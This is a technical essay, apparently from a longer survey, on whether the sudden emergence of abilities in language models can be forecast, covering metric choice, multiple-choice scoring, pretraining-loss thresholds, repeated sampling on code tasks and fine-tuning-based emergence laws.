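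Wei, whose 2022 paper defined emergence, defends exact match as the right measure in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. A user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, Wei argues that giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and that any way of assigning the credit would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let people predict exact match from small models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could, and his own 2022 measurements of the loss had not allowed such predictions.

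Miranda answers that people don't usually judge one another so strictly. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit in a mathematics exam, and nobody concludes that the student can't do mathematics. He suggests looking for metrics that are close to what users want but change less abruptly. This is a fair point about what it means to have an ability, and it matters for claims that small models "can't add". But someone who uses a model's sums in a tax return still needs them to be exactly right. The paper says that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that its authors knew of no studies on whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind.

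There is also the matter of choosing the substitute before the jump. Once a curve is known, one can always find a transformation that straightens it, and this has no predictive value. Edit distance is not open to that criticism in the case of arithmetic, because it is a standard measure and anyone could have applied it to the small models' answers in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues offer forecasters some general advice as well. They recommend continuous or linear metrics, or, for those who prefer strict ones, test sets large enough to measure very low success rates. (A related approach is to have the model attempt each problem many times.)

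Tianshi Li of Northeastern University says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the paper offers no way to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable." Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that the transition is much more predictable than people think. Both can be right about arithmetic, because the token-level trend may be predictable while the date when a particular strict test will show the improvement is not.

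Some abilities may have no suitable substitute metric. A forecaster can score a sum digit by digit. But Windows on Theory argues that we may not know how to divide many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, into simpler parts whose progress we could track, particularly before any model has solved the task. If a proof depends on a dozen steps that nobody has identified, a forecaster can't measure how often small models get each one right. The forecaster could still measure the loss on a finished proof, but that loss depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on the steps that matter.

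A continuous measure is not always smooth. Wei shows that the loss on BIG-bench's task of converting text into the International Phonetic Alphabet has a sharp bend that would be hard to predict. On modified arithmetic, he finds the loss only slightly smoother than the score. Ye and colleagues' predictor accurately predicted performance on modified arithmetic without any smooth measure of progress, because it could learn the jump from related results.

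### How much of emergence comes from measurement

Schaeffer and colleagues softened some of their claims between their May 2023 preprint and the version published that December. One caption in the preprint ends by concluding that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". The published caption concludes only that the choice of metrics can explain the observations without a fundamental change in the models, though its opening sentence still makes the stronger claim. In the published paper, they also state that none of their results should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They allow that some of these abilities may be genuinely abrupt while others come from the metric.

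The more sweeping version of the claim reached the public anyway. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Arithmetic results from four models can't support that kind of forecast. It would need at least a smooth measure of the relevant abilities and a tested way of converting that measure into the outcomes people worry about. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still treated forecasting emergent behaviour as work to be done, and described the combination of predictable overall progress and unpredictable specific abilities as a source of risk.

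Later evidence suggests that measurement is only part of the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases, but that other sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. Some of these transitions occur on multiple-choice tests, and another occurs in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues scored small addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous counterpart of exact match, and models trained with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters.

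Berti and colleagues describe another case, in which Gu and others studied how models memorize facts by mixing a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size. Both transitions were visible in the loss, so a strict scoring rule can't have produced them.

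By contrast, a study by Sun and Wang, covered in the same survey, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including one of school mathematics, and for 4,569 models on six harder ones, including one of competition mathematics. Performance changed gradually with size, and on some benchmarks it rose and fell along the way. This is evidence against the idea that language models generally show a jump at a fixed size. It is weaker evidence about any one model family, because models from different developers may acquire the same ability at different sizes. The average over thousands of models would then rise gradually even if each family's own curve had a jump.

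## Multiple-choice tests

Giving partial credit removed some of GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic scores, but it works less well on multiple-choice tests. There the score depends on how probable the right option is under the model compared with the wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of both. Two papers from 2024 explain much of the difficulty, one by following the calculation of a score step by step and the other by plotting scores against pretraining loss.

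### One question in four steps

Researchers usually give a multiple-choice test by showing the model a question and looking up the probability it assigns to each listed option as the next piece of text. The most probable option counts as its answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks this calculation into steps.

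It begins with the log-probability of the right option over the model's whole vocabulary, where that option competes with everything else the model could write. Raising $e$ to this number gives the option's probability, $p(\text{right})$. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the right option's share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The final score is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't. Here is an invented question with four options and three models of increasing size:

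| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| Log-probability of the right option | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.20 |
| Share of the right option | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right option's log-probability rises steadily, but its share of the probability on the listed options stays the same, because the combined probability of the wrong options grows at the same rate. This can happen when a model learns that one of the listed answers should come next without learning which. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 only because the strongest wrong option loses a little of its share to the other two wrong options and falls below the right one.

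Suppose a forecaster extends both trends from the small and medium models in a straight line. The forecast for the right option is 0.30, which is exactly correct. The forecast for the strongest wrong option is 0.32, so the forecaster expects the large model to get the question wrong. But the actual value for that wrong option is 0.29, so the large model gets the question right. An error of 0.03 on one wrong option was enough to make the forecaster predict the wrong result.

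On a question with four options, the model always answers correctly if it gives the correct option more than 0.5 of the probability, and always answers incorrectly if it gives that option less than 0.25. Between those values, the score depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options.

### How much each step loses

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated these scores for every question in twelve well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, and MMLU. They used five families of open models. The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models varied in size, from 14 million to 13 billion parameters. For OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, they used snapshots of 7-billion-parameter models at different points in training. For each question and family, they measured how closely each score correlated with training compute.

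The table gives their results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The Brier score in the fourth row is a continuous metric. It adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | About 90% |
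| Probability of the right option | The same, for rank correlations |
| Share among the listed options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Little or no further change |
| Right or wrong | Lower still |

The second step can't change a rank correlation, because a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. Most of the weakening comes from the third step, which brings the wrong options into the calculation. The ordering of the correlations, from log-probability (highest) to right-or-wrong scoring (lowest), held in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarizing the correlations.

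Part of the loss in the last step occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't correlate perfectly with compute. If a question switches cleanly from wrong to right at the last of eight models, the rank correlation is only 0.58, and even a switch halfway through gives only 0.87. The drop from 90% to 40% isn't affected, because a share can take any value between 0 and 1.

These correlations are for single questions, but forecasters usually want to predict the score on a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over questions won't remove the difficulty. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score, depending on which option was close to winning, so the fluctuations don't simply cancel. That is true, but a benchmark's average can still rise smoothly while scores on its individual questions jump abruptly, just as an average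 over many tasks can.

The researchers also did not try to forecast a larger model's results from those of smaller ones. They calculated the correlations using every model's results, and they acknowledge that a useful predictor would have to identify a change well before it happens. The paper therefore shows where predictability is lost but not how large a forecast's error would be. The models were also smaller than the paper's title suggests. The largest training run used about 10²³ FLOPs, a third of GPT-3's.

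### Forecasting the wrong options

The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark isn't enough to forecast accuracy, because a model gets a question wrong if any one wrong option is more probable than the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which offers some hope for forecasting. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could fit and extend a separate trend for each option.

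Sometimes it is obvious why models favor a wrong option. Wu and Lo give the example of an MMLU question about where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave this answer an average probability of 18%, but gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that learned more physics but still ignored the negation would do worse on this question.

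Wu and Lo tested 56 models using a continuous metric that depends only on the right option's share. The jump disappeared on a BIG-bench task with questions in Persian, but a sharp rise remained on MMLU and on a multiple-choice version of arithmetic. They sorted the questions by how well the small models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and improved again. The overall score stayed flat where these two trends roughly cancelled out.

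They used this pattern to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the point where accuracy took off, then extended both curves and averaged them. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But Wu and Lo found the take-off point by inspecting the complete accuracy curve, and chose the shapes of their two curves to suit the patterns they had seen. Someone with data only from the flat region would have neither advantage. Their results show that the small models' answers contain useful information, but not that the method can forecast a rise in advance.

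### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead of model size or compute. They argue that loss better describes how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

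They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested snapshots taken about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and nearly the same architecture. The twelve tests covered six kinds of task, including reading comprehension, general knowledge and school mathematics, each in both languages.

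On each test, results from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. When the results were plotted against compute, each size had its own curve on most tests. Published results for Pythia and Meta's LLaMA models also fit this pattern, except early in training for the largest LLaMA.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese collection of exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed, for all three of the larger models. The 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on all four. Du and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

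$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ increases as the loss falls. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This keeps the first half of Wei and colleagues' definition and leaves out the requirement that extrapolation fails.

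To test whether strict scoring had created the thresholds, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only to a level a model can reach without using the question. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, yet neither model has learned anything about which answers are right. On both tests, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

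Du and colleagues apply the same argument to Schaeffer's 2023 paper, where jumps on BIG-bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest model in that paper did better than uniform guessing. The calculation assumes that the paper scaled its scores in a particular way, which they inferred from the values in its graphs.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers mostly support each other. Both find that using the Brier score does not remove the difficulty, and Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits the flat regions that Du and colleagues found. If the right and wrong options gain probability at similar rates, the loss on right answers improves while accuracy stays at chance. Du and colleagues make this point about *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which found that the perplexity of right answers improved smoothly. The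 perplexity of wrong answers improved too, and the two separated only late in training.

Du and colleagues seem to disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about whether scores are predictable because the two groups measure different things. Du and colleagues average over a whole test (14,042 questions for MMLU) and ask whether models with the same loss get the same score. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether the result on one question follows compute. A benchmark's average can depend closely on loss even if nobody can tell which questions the next model will get right.

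But the explanation about wrong options doesn't cover all four thresholds, because in GSM8K the model writes its own answer rather than choosing from a list. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam tests, so exact-match scoring could still explain part of the flat region in GSM8K. The multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain the thresholds either, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that RACE is simply easier.

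### What a threshold predicts

The formula can't locate a threshold before any model has crossed it. If every model so far has a loss above 2.3 and scores 25% on MMLU, the threshold could be 2.2 or 1.8. The curve $f$ is also unknown, so even a correct guess about the threshold wouldn't give the scores beyond it.

Once one model has crossed the loss threshold, developers can use that threshold to forecast when other models will cross it. Du's 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs to train, and the 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 times as much. A developer could have found the threshold with the smaller model and used a scaling law for loss to estimate when the larger one would reach it. This method extrapolates in size but not in loss, because the smaller model has to reach the threshold first.

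That restriction rules out many of the abilities forecasters most want to know about. With the constants DeepMind published for the loss formula in 2022, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.0, however much text it trains on, so testing it could never reveal a threshold at 1.8.

The number 2.2 doesn't carry over to other training setups either. The same constants give a loss of 2.15 for a model with 6 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, yet Du's model with that size and amount of training data still scored close to chance. Du and colleagues warn that loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between models.

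All four thresholds were near 2.2, so a forecaster might still guess a new task's threshold from those of similar tasks. But the four tests are two pairs of closely related tests, and one is a translation of another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated tests would be. Du and colleagues say that new tipping points are not guaranteed to appear at larger scales.

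### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the first step in Schaeffer and colleagues' account, that probabilities are easier to track than accuracy. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the loss on a group of downstream tasks loosely followed the general loss in models that used up to 1 billion parameters per token, even though accuracy was still near chance on every task except HellaSwag. Magnusson and others compared 25 training corpora and found that measures based on answer probabilities could help predict which would be best for a 1-billion-parameter model, using 0.01% of that model's training compute.

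Tests of Du and colleagues' claim that models with equal loss perform equally well have had mixed results. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on an architecture that Du and colleagues had left out. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much compute per token. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens.

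Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved as it fell. On GSM8K, performance improved up to a point and then sometimes got worse as the loss kept falling. At the same pretraining loss, models that used more compute per token did better at mathematical reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation at test time removed the difference.

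So for GSM8K, one of Du's four emergent tests, loss alone doesn't determine the score. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights had similar effects. This is hard to reconcile with Mayilvahanan and others' finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities at equal loss even if such settings differ. Lourie and colleagues based their method for comparing designs on that finding. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) is closer to Du's result, reporting a tight relationship between loss and error on a group of tasks however many experts were inactive. Both studies could be right if the relationship holds for knowledge and language understanding but not for multi-step mathematics.

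Loss predicts scores much less well when models come from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice tests. The models' loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores, so a loss threshold would help little in comparing finished models. This is consistent with the results of Du and colleagues, who kept the training text fixed and tested models before any further training.

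Patel and colleagues got better results by having each model read worked solutions and recording its probabilities at every token. Some of their 80 measures capture how confidently the model favours a wrong token, much as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would suggest. Combinations of these measures, fitted on other benchmarks, ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81. But the simpler combinations most often used measures of agreement with the solution and of general uncertainty, so the improvement isn't specific evidence for the role of wrong answers. Ranking existing models by how well they will do on a test also doesn't predict the scale at which a model will first rise above chance.

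## Code generation with success rates near zero

A random program almost never solves a programming problem, so a small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has probably learned something relevant. Researchers can measure such a low success rate by running enough attempts. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, the points a model gets by guessing hide small amounts of real ability. OpenAI used success rates on programming problems to forecast GPT-4's performance, and other researchers have since tried the approach at much lower rates.

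### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems. Each one gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An attempt succeeds if the code passes all of the problem's unit tests, which run the function and check its results. A model's pass rate on a problem is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula that the company fitted to smaller models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute:

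$$-\operatorname{E}_P\left[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $\operatorname{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive fitted constants. OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began.

OpenAI presents the formula as an empirical fit, but there are good reasons to average the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of a model's probability of generating a particular program is the negative of its total loss on the program's tokens, and loss tends to follow a power law. Averaging logarithms also makes progress on hard problems more visible. Suppose a model's pass rates on two problems are 50% and 0.1%, and a larger model's are 50% and 1%. The ordinary average rises only from 25.05% to 25.5%, although the larger model is ten times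 as likely to solve the hard problem. The average natural logarithm rises by 1.15, which means the geometric mean of the pass rates roughly triples.

One disadvantage of the average logarithm is that it doesn't determine the benchmark score. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems has the same average logarithm as one with 30% on both, but the first solves 50% of the problems on average and the second 30%. OpenAI partly addressed this by sorting the problems into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them and forecasting each group separately.

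The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems. On the third-easiest group, the only one the report graphs, GPT-4's result was very close to the forecast. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI suspects that the formula holds for all 164 problems, but it couldn't estimate very low pass rates well enough to check.

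This is a long extrapolation, and because it was registered in advance, the curve could not have been chosen to fit the result. But the forecast covers only problems that the smaller models could already solve occasionally, so it leaves out any on which GPT-4 might have gained an entirely new ability. The report also does not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the forecast.

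OpenAI gives the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even when the outcome went against them. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so anyone extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

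### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that many small models have low but steadily improving pass rates that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. The table shows what happens if a model attempts each of 200 problems once, with the same pass rate on every problem.

| Pass rate | Average attempts for one success | Chance of scoring zero on 200 problems |
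|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times as good as one with 1 in 10,000, but both will probably score zero. To tell them apart, Hu and colleagues make more attempts at the same problems. Their method, PassUntil, has the model generate answers to a problem until $r$ of them pass, then divides $r$ by the total number of attempts $K$:

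$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

The PassUntil experiments usually set $r$ to 1 or 2 and limit attempts to 10,000 per problem for HumanEval and 100,000 for other tasks. PassUntil estimates the pass rate itself, so a forecaster doesn't need to convert a substitute such as edit distance back into the score users care about.

An estimate based on one success is rough. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 10% chance that the first success comes within about 1,050 attempts and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23,000. The estimates are also too high on average, because an early success produces a very large value of $1/K$. At this pass rate, they average about nine times the true value if $r$ is 1 and about twice if $r$ is 2. Making a fixed number of attempts avoids this bias. Hu and colleagues may have done so for HumanEval, since the pass rates they print for two of its problems are all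 multiples of 1/1,600.

### The forecast for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

To turn these measurements into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Multiplying the token probabilities together, as with exact match in arithmetic, gives

$$\text{PU} \approx e^{-cN^{-a}}$$

where $c$ and $a$ are constants for the task. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with parameters in place of compute. A plot of $\ln(-\ln \text{PU})$ against $\ln N$ should then be a straight line, which is easy to extend.

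The formula can produce what looks like a jump. Suppose $-\ln \text{PU}$ halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, and the smallest model has a pass rate of 0.01%. Models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger then have pass rates of 1%, 10% and 32%. An ordinary test would record almost no passes for the two smallest models, but someone who had measured both of their pass rates precisely could predict the other two.

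Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. One series learned only from code and the other from a mixture of code and general text. The researchers used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the pass rate of the largest. They tried fitting one curve to the average pass rate on a test and a separate curve to each problem. The percentages in brackets are errors relative to the actual rate.

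| Task | Training text | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | A curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% (+9%) | 5.99% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% (+21%) | 4.40% (+3%) |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.35% | 0.38% (+9%) | 0.35% (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.26% | 0.24% (−9%) | 0.31% (+19%) |

The abstract highlights the 0.05% error, the smallest of the eight. If the researchers made 1,600 attempts at each problem, chance would typically change the measured pass rate by more than 0.05%, so such close agreement was partly luck. Errors of 2% to 20% summarize the results more fairly, and they are still small.

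Fitting a separate curve to each problem helps because problems improve at very different rates. As the code-trained models grew from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. An average over both would mostly reflect the easy problem. The researchers' best forecast combined repeated sampling with a second method for problems with too few successes to fit a curve. For those, they forecast the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using a relationship they had found on easier problems.

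The result for Emoji Movie, where a model has to name a film from a row of emojis, is the most relevant to emergence because researchers often cite the task as an example of it. But the largest model had a pass rate of only 0.26%, so an ordinary test of the 41 questions would most likely have given it a score of zero. Hu and colleagues predicted progress within the flat region, before the steep rise that made the task famous. The last step in scale was also small, since the largest model took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the one before it. It took about 1/400 as much as GPT-3.

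### Growth faster than the usual law

A straight line didn't fit the results on some other tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks called "unnatural in-context learning", each with only 20 questions. In these tasks, a model has to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate accelerated as models got larger, even after allowing for the usual law, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge.

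Hu and colleagues prove that if a task requires several correct steps, and each step follows the usual law at its own rate, growth slows down relative to the law. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the slowest step increasingly limits the whole. Multi-step reasoning, a popular explanation for emergence, can therefore make a score look abrupt on an ordinary graph, but it can't explain this acceleration.

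They propose instead that a network contains several circuits, groups of connected parts that each carry out a procedure, and that the model succeeds if any one circuit does. Here is an invented example in which two circuits each follow the usual law:

| Parameters | Pass rate with circuit A | Pass rate with circuit B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
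| 100 million | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.13% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Circuit A might rely on memorized patterns and circuit B on a general rule that small models can't apply well. Fitting the law to the first two values in the last column gives a predicted pass rate of about 0.6% for the largest model, but the actual rate is 3.2%.

A formula that assumes two circuits fitted the five tasks better than the usual law. This is weak support for the explanation, because the formula has four constants instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. The researchers didn't look for the circuits inside the models, and they describe their own check of the explanation as superficial. They fitted curves to these tasks but made no forecasts. If the explanation is right, precise measurements of small models won't always be enough to predict how larger ones perform, because a circuit that contributes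 almost nothing in small models may dominate in larger ones.

### What repeated sampling can't measure

Sampling takes little compute at first, but the amount rises quickly as the pass rate falls. Suppose a 1.5-billion-parameter model has a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 on each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and each attempt takes 200 tokens. Getting one success per problem takes about 1.6 million attempts in total, or roughly 0.4% of the compute that Hu and colleagues used to train their model of that size. At 1 in 10 million, it would take more than three times the training compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a method that uses less compute by studying how to divide a budget of 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict the results of up to 1,000 attempts.

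Nobody could check 1.6 million programs by hand, so the method needs an automatic test, and the test has to be very reliable. If a model's true pass rate is 1 in 10,000 and the test wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000, false passes will outnumber real ones ten to one. Hu and colleagues had this problem with Emoji Movie, where an answer counted as correct if it contained the film's title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", and small models passed those questions about as often as large ones. The researchers removed 9 of the original 50 questions for this reason, and also removed three Date Understanding questions whose answers could be copied from the text.

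Guessing causes the same problem on multiple-choice tests, and Hu and colleagues don't apply PassUntil to them. It would take about 75 million answers for a pass rate of 25.01% to be two standard errors above the 25% expected by chance.

The method also fails when no small model ever succeeds. After 100,000 failed attempts, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the pass rate is below about 3 in 100,000, but it could be 1 in a million or practically zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly gets around this by using the probabilities a model gives to key words in a harmful answer, which can be measured even if the model never writes that answer. Its method successfully forecast from a small set of queries how often high probabilities would occur in a much larger set. But it extrapolates to more queries for the same model, not to a larger model.

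Patel and colleagues take measurements while a model reads worked solutions, which requires no sampling. Using these measurements to forecast accuracy later in training roughly halved the error of existing methods across an 18-fold range of compute.

### How far ahead these forecasts work

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a formula modelled on OpenAI's. They used public Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. Their formula uses the logarithm of the average pass rate, instead of the average of the logarithms, and adds a constant for error that more compute doesn't remove.

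On GSM8K, forecasts for the largest model were reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of its compute. OpenAI had extrapolated across at least a 1,000-fold difference in compute. Even the reliable forecasts were off by about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate, so a true pass rate of 2% would be forecast as about 1.4% or 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues note that OpenAI's sorting of problems by difficulty may improve forecasts, and suggest testing which techniques help most.

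They also varied the number of attempts that count towards the score. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 on a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts, so allowing more attempts can lift a score out of the flat region. Allowing more attempts also made the fitted curves steeper. But with 10,000 attempts, a reliable forecast needed models whose compute was within a factor of about 30 of the target's. A good forecast of success in 10,000 attempts is also of limited use to someone who needs the first answer to be right.

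Predicting the pass rate from the probability of a reference solution gave much more stable constants on GSM8K, even when the fitted models had used 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall. The formula also requires the large model's own probability, so someone forecasting before training would have to predict that first.

### Disclosures by Apple and Google DeepMind

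In December 2025, researchers at Apple published a test of a similar law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, along with their training losses and test results. They fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the score on a benchmark, to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. On HumanEval, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or about 5% of the actual score. On LBPP, another set of programming problems, they were off by 1.5 points, which was 13% of the lower scores there.

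These results show that the law can work for ordinary code scores over short distances. They provide little evidence about abilities that haven't yet appeared, because the researchers left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance. Such scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. PassUntil was meant to measure performance in this range.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and preparing safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach them. They assume that general capabilities won't make large jumps if compute and research effort increase gradually. Even if they are right, a particular dangerous ability could still accelerate, as the pass rates on five of Hu's tasks did.

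## Fine-tuning small models to forecast a larger one

Repeated sampling doesn't help a forecaster if the small models never succeed. Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model a little further on examples of one task, can provide other early evidence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned small models that scored near chance and used the results to forecast when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning. The forecasts were close on four well-known tests, but only for models with about two to four times as much training compute as the small ones.

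### How fine-tuning moves the jump

The researchers tested snapshots from throughout the training runs of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter OpenLLaMA models, which are open reproductions of Meta's LLaMA models. Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pretraining loss. With few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, scores on MMLU and GSM8K were flat and then rose.

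After fine-tuning, the curves had the same shape but began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task. The shift grew with the amount of fine-tuning data and was the same for models of different sizes with equal loss. Researchers can therefore use a small model to find where the rise begins after fine-tuning on 5,000, 1,000 or 250 examples, even if the model is too weak to show where it begins with six examples in the prompt.

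### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues describe each curve as a flat line that turns into a rising one:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the score in the flat region, $A$ is the steepness of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. They then let $E$ depend on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

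They call this an emergence law. To forecast the few-shot result, they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in the prompt. Here is an invented case with $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$:

| Examples | Loss at which scores begin to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 |
| 250 | 2.10 |
| 6 (in the prompt) | 1.83 |

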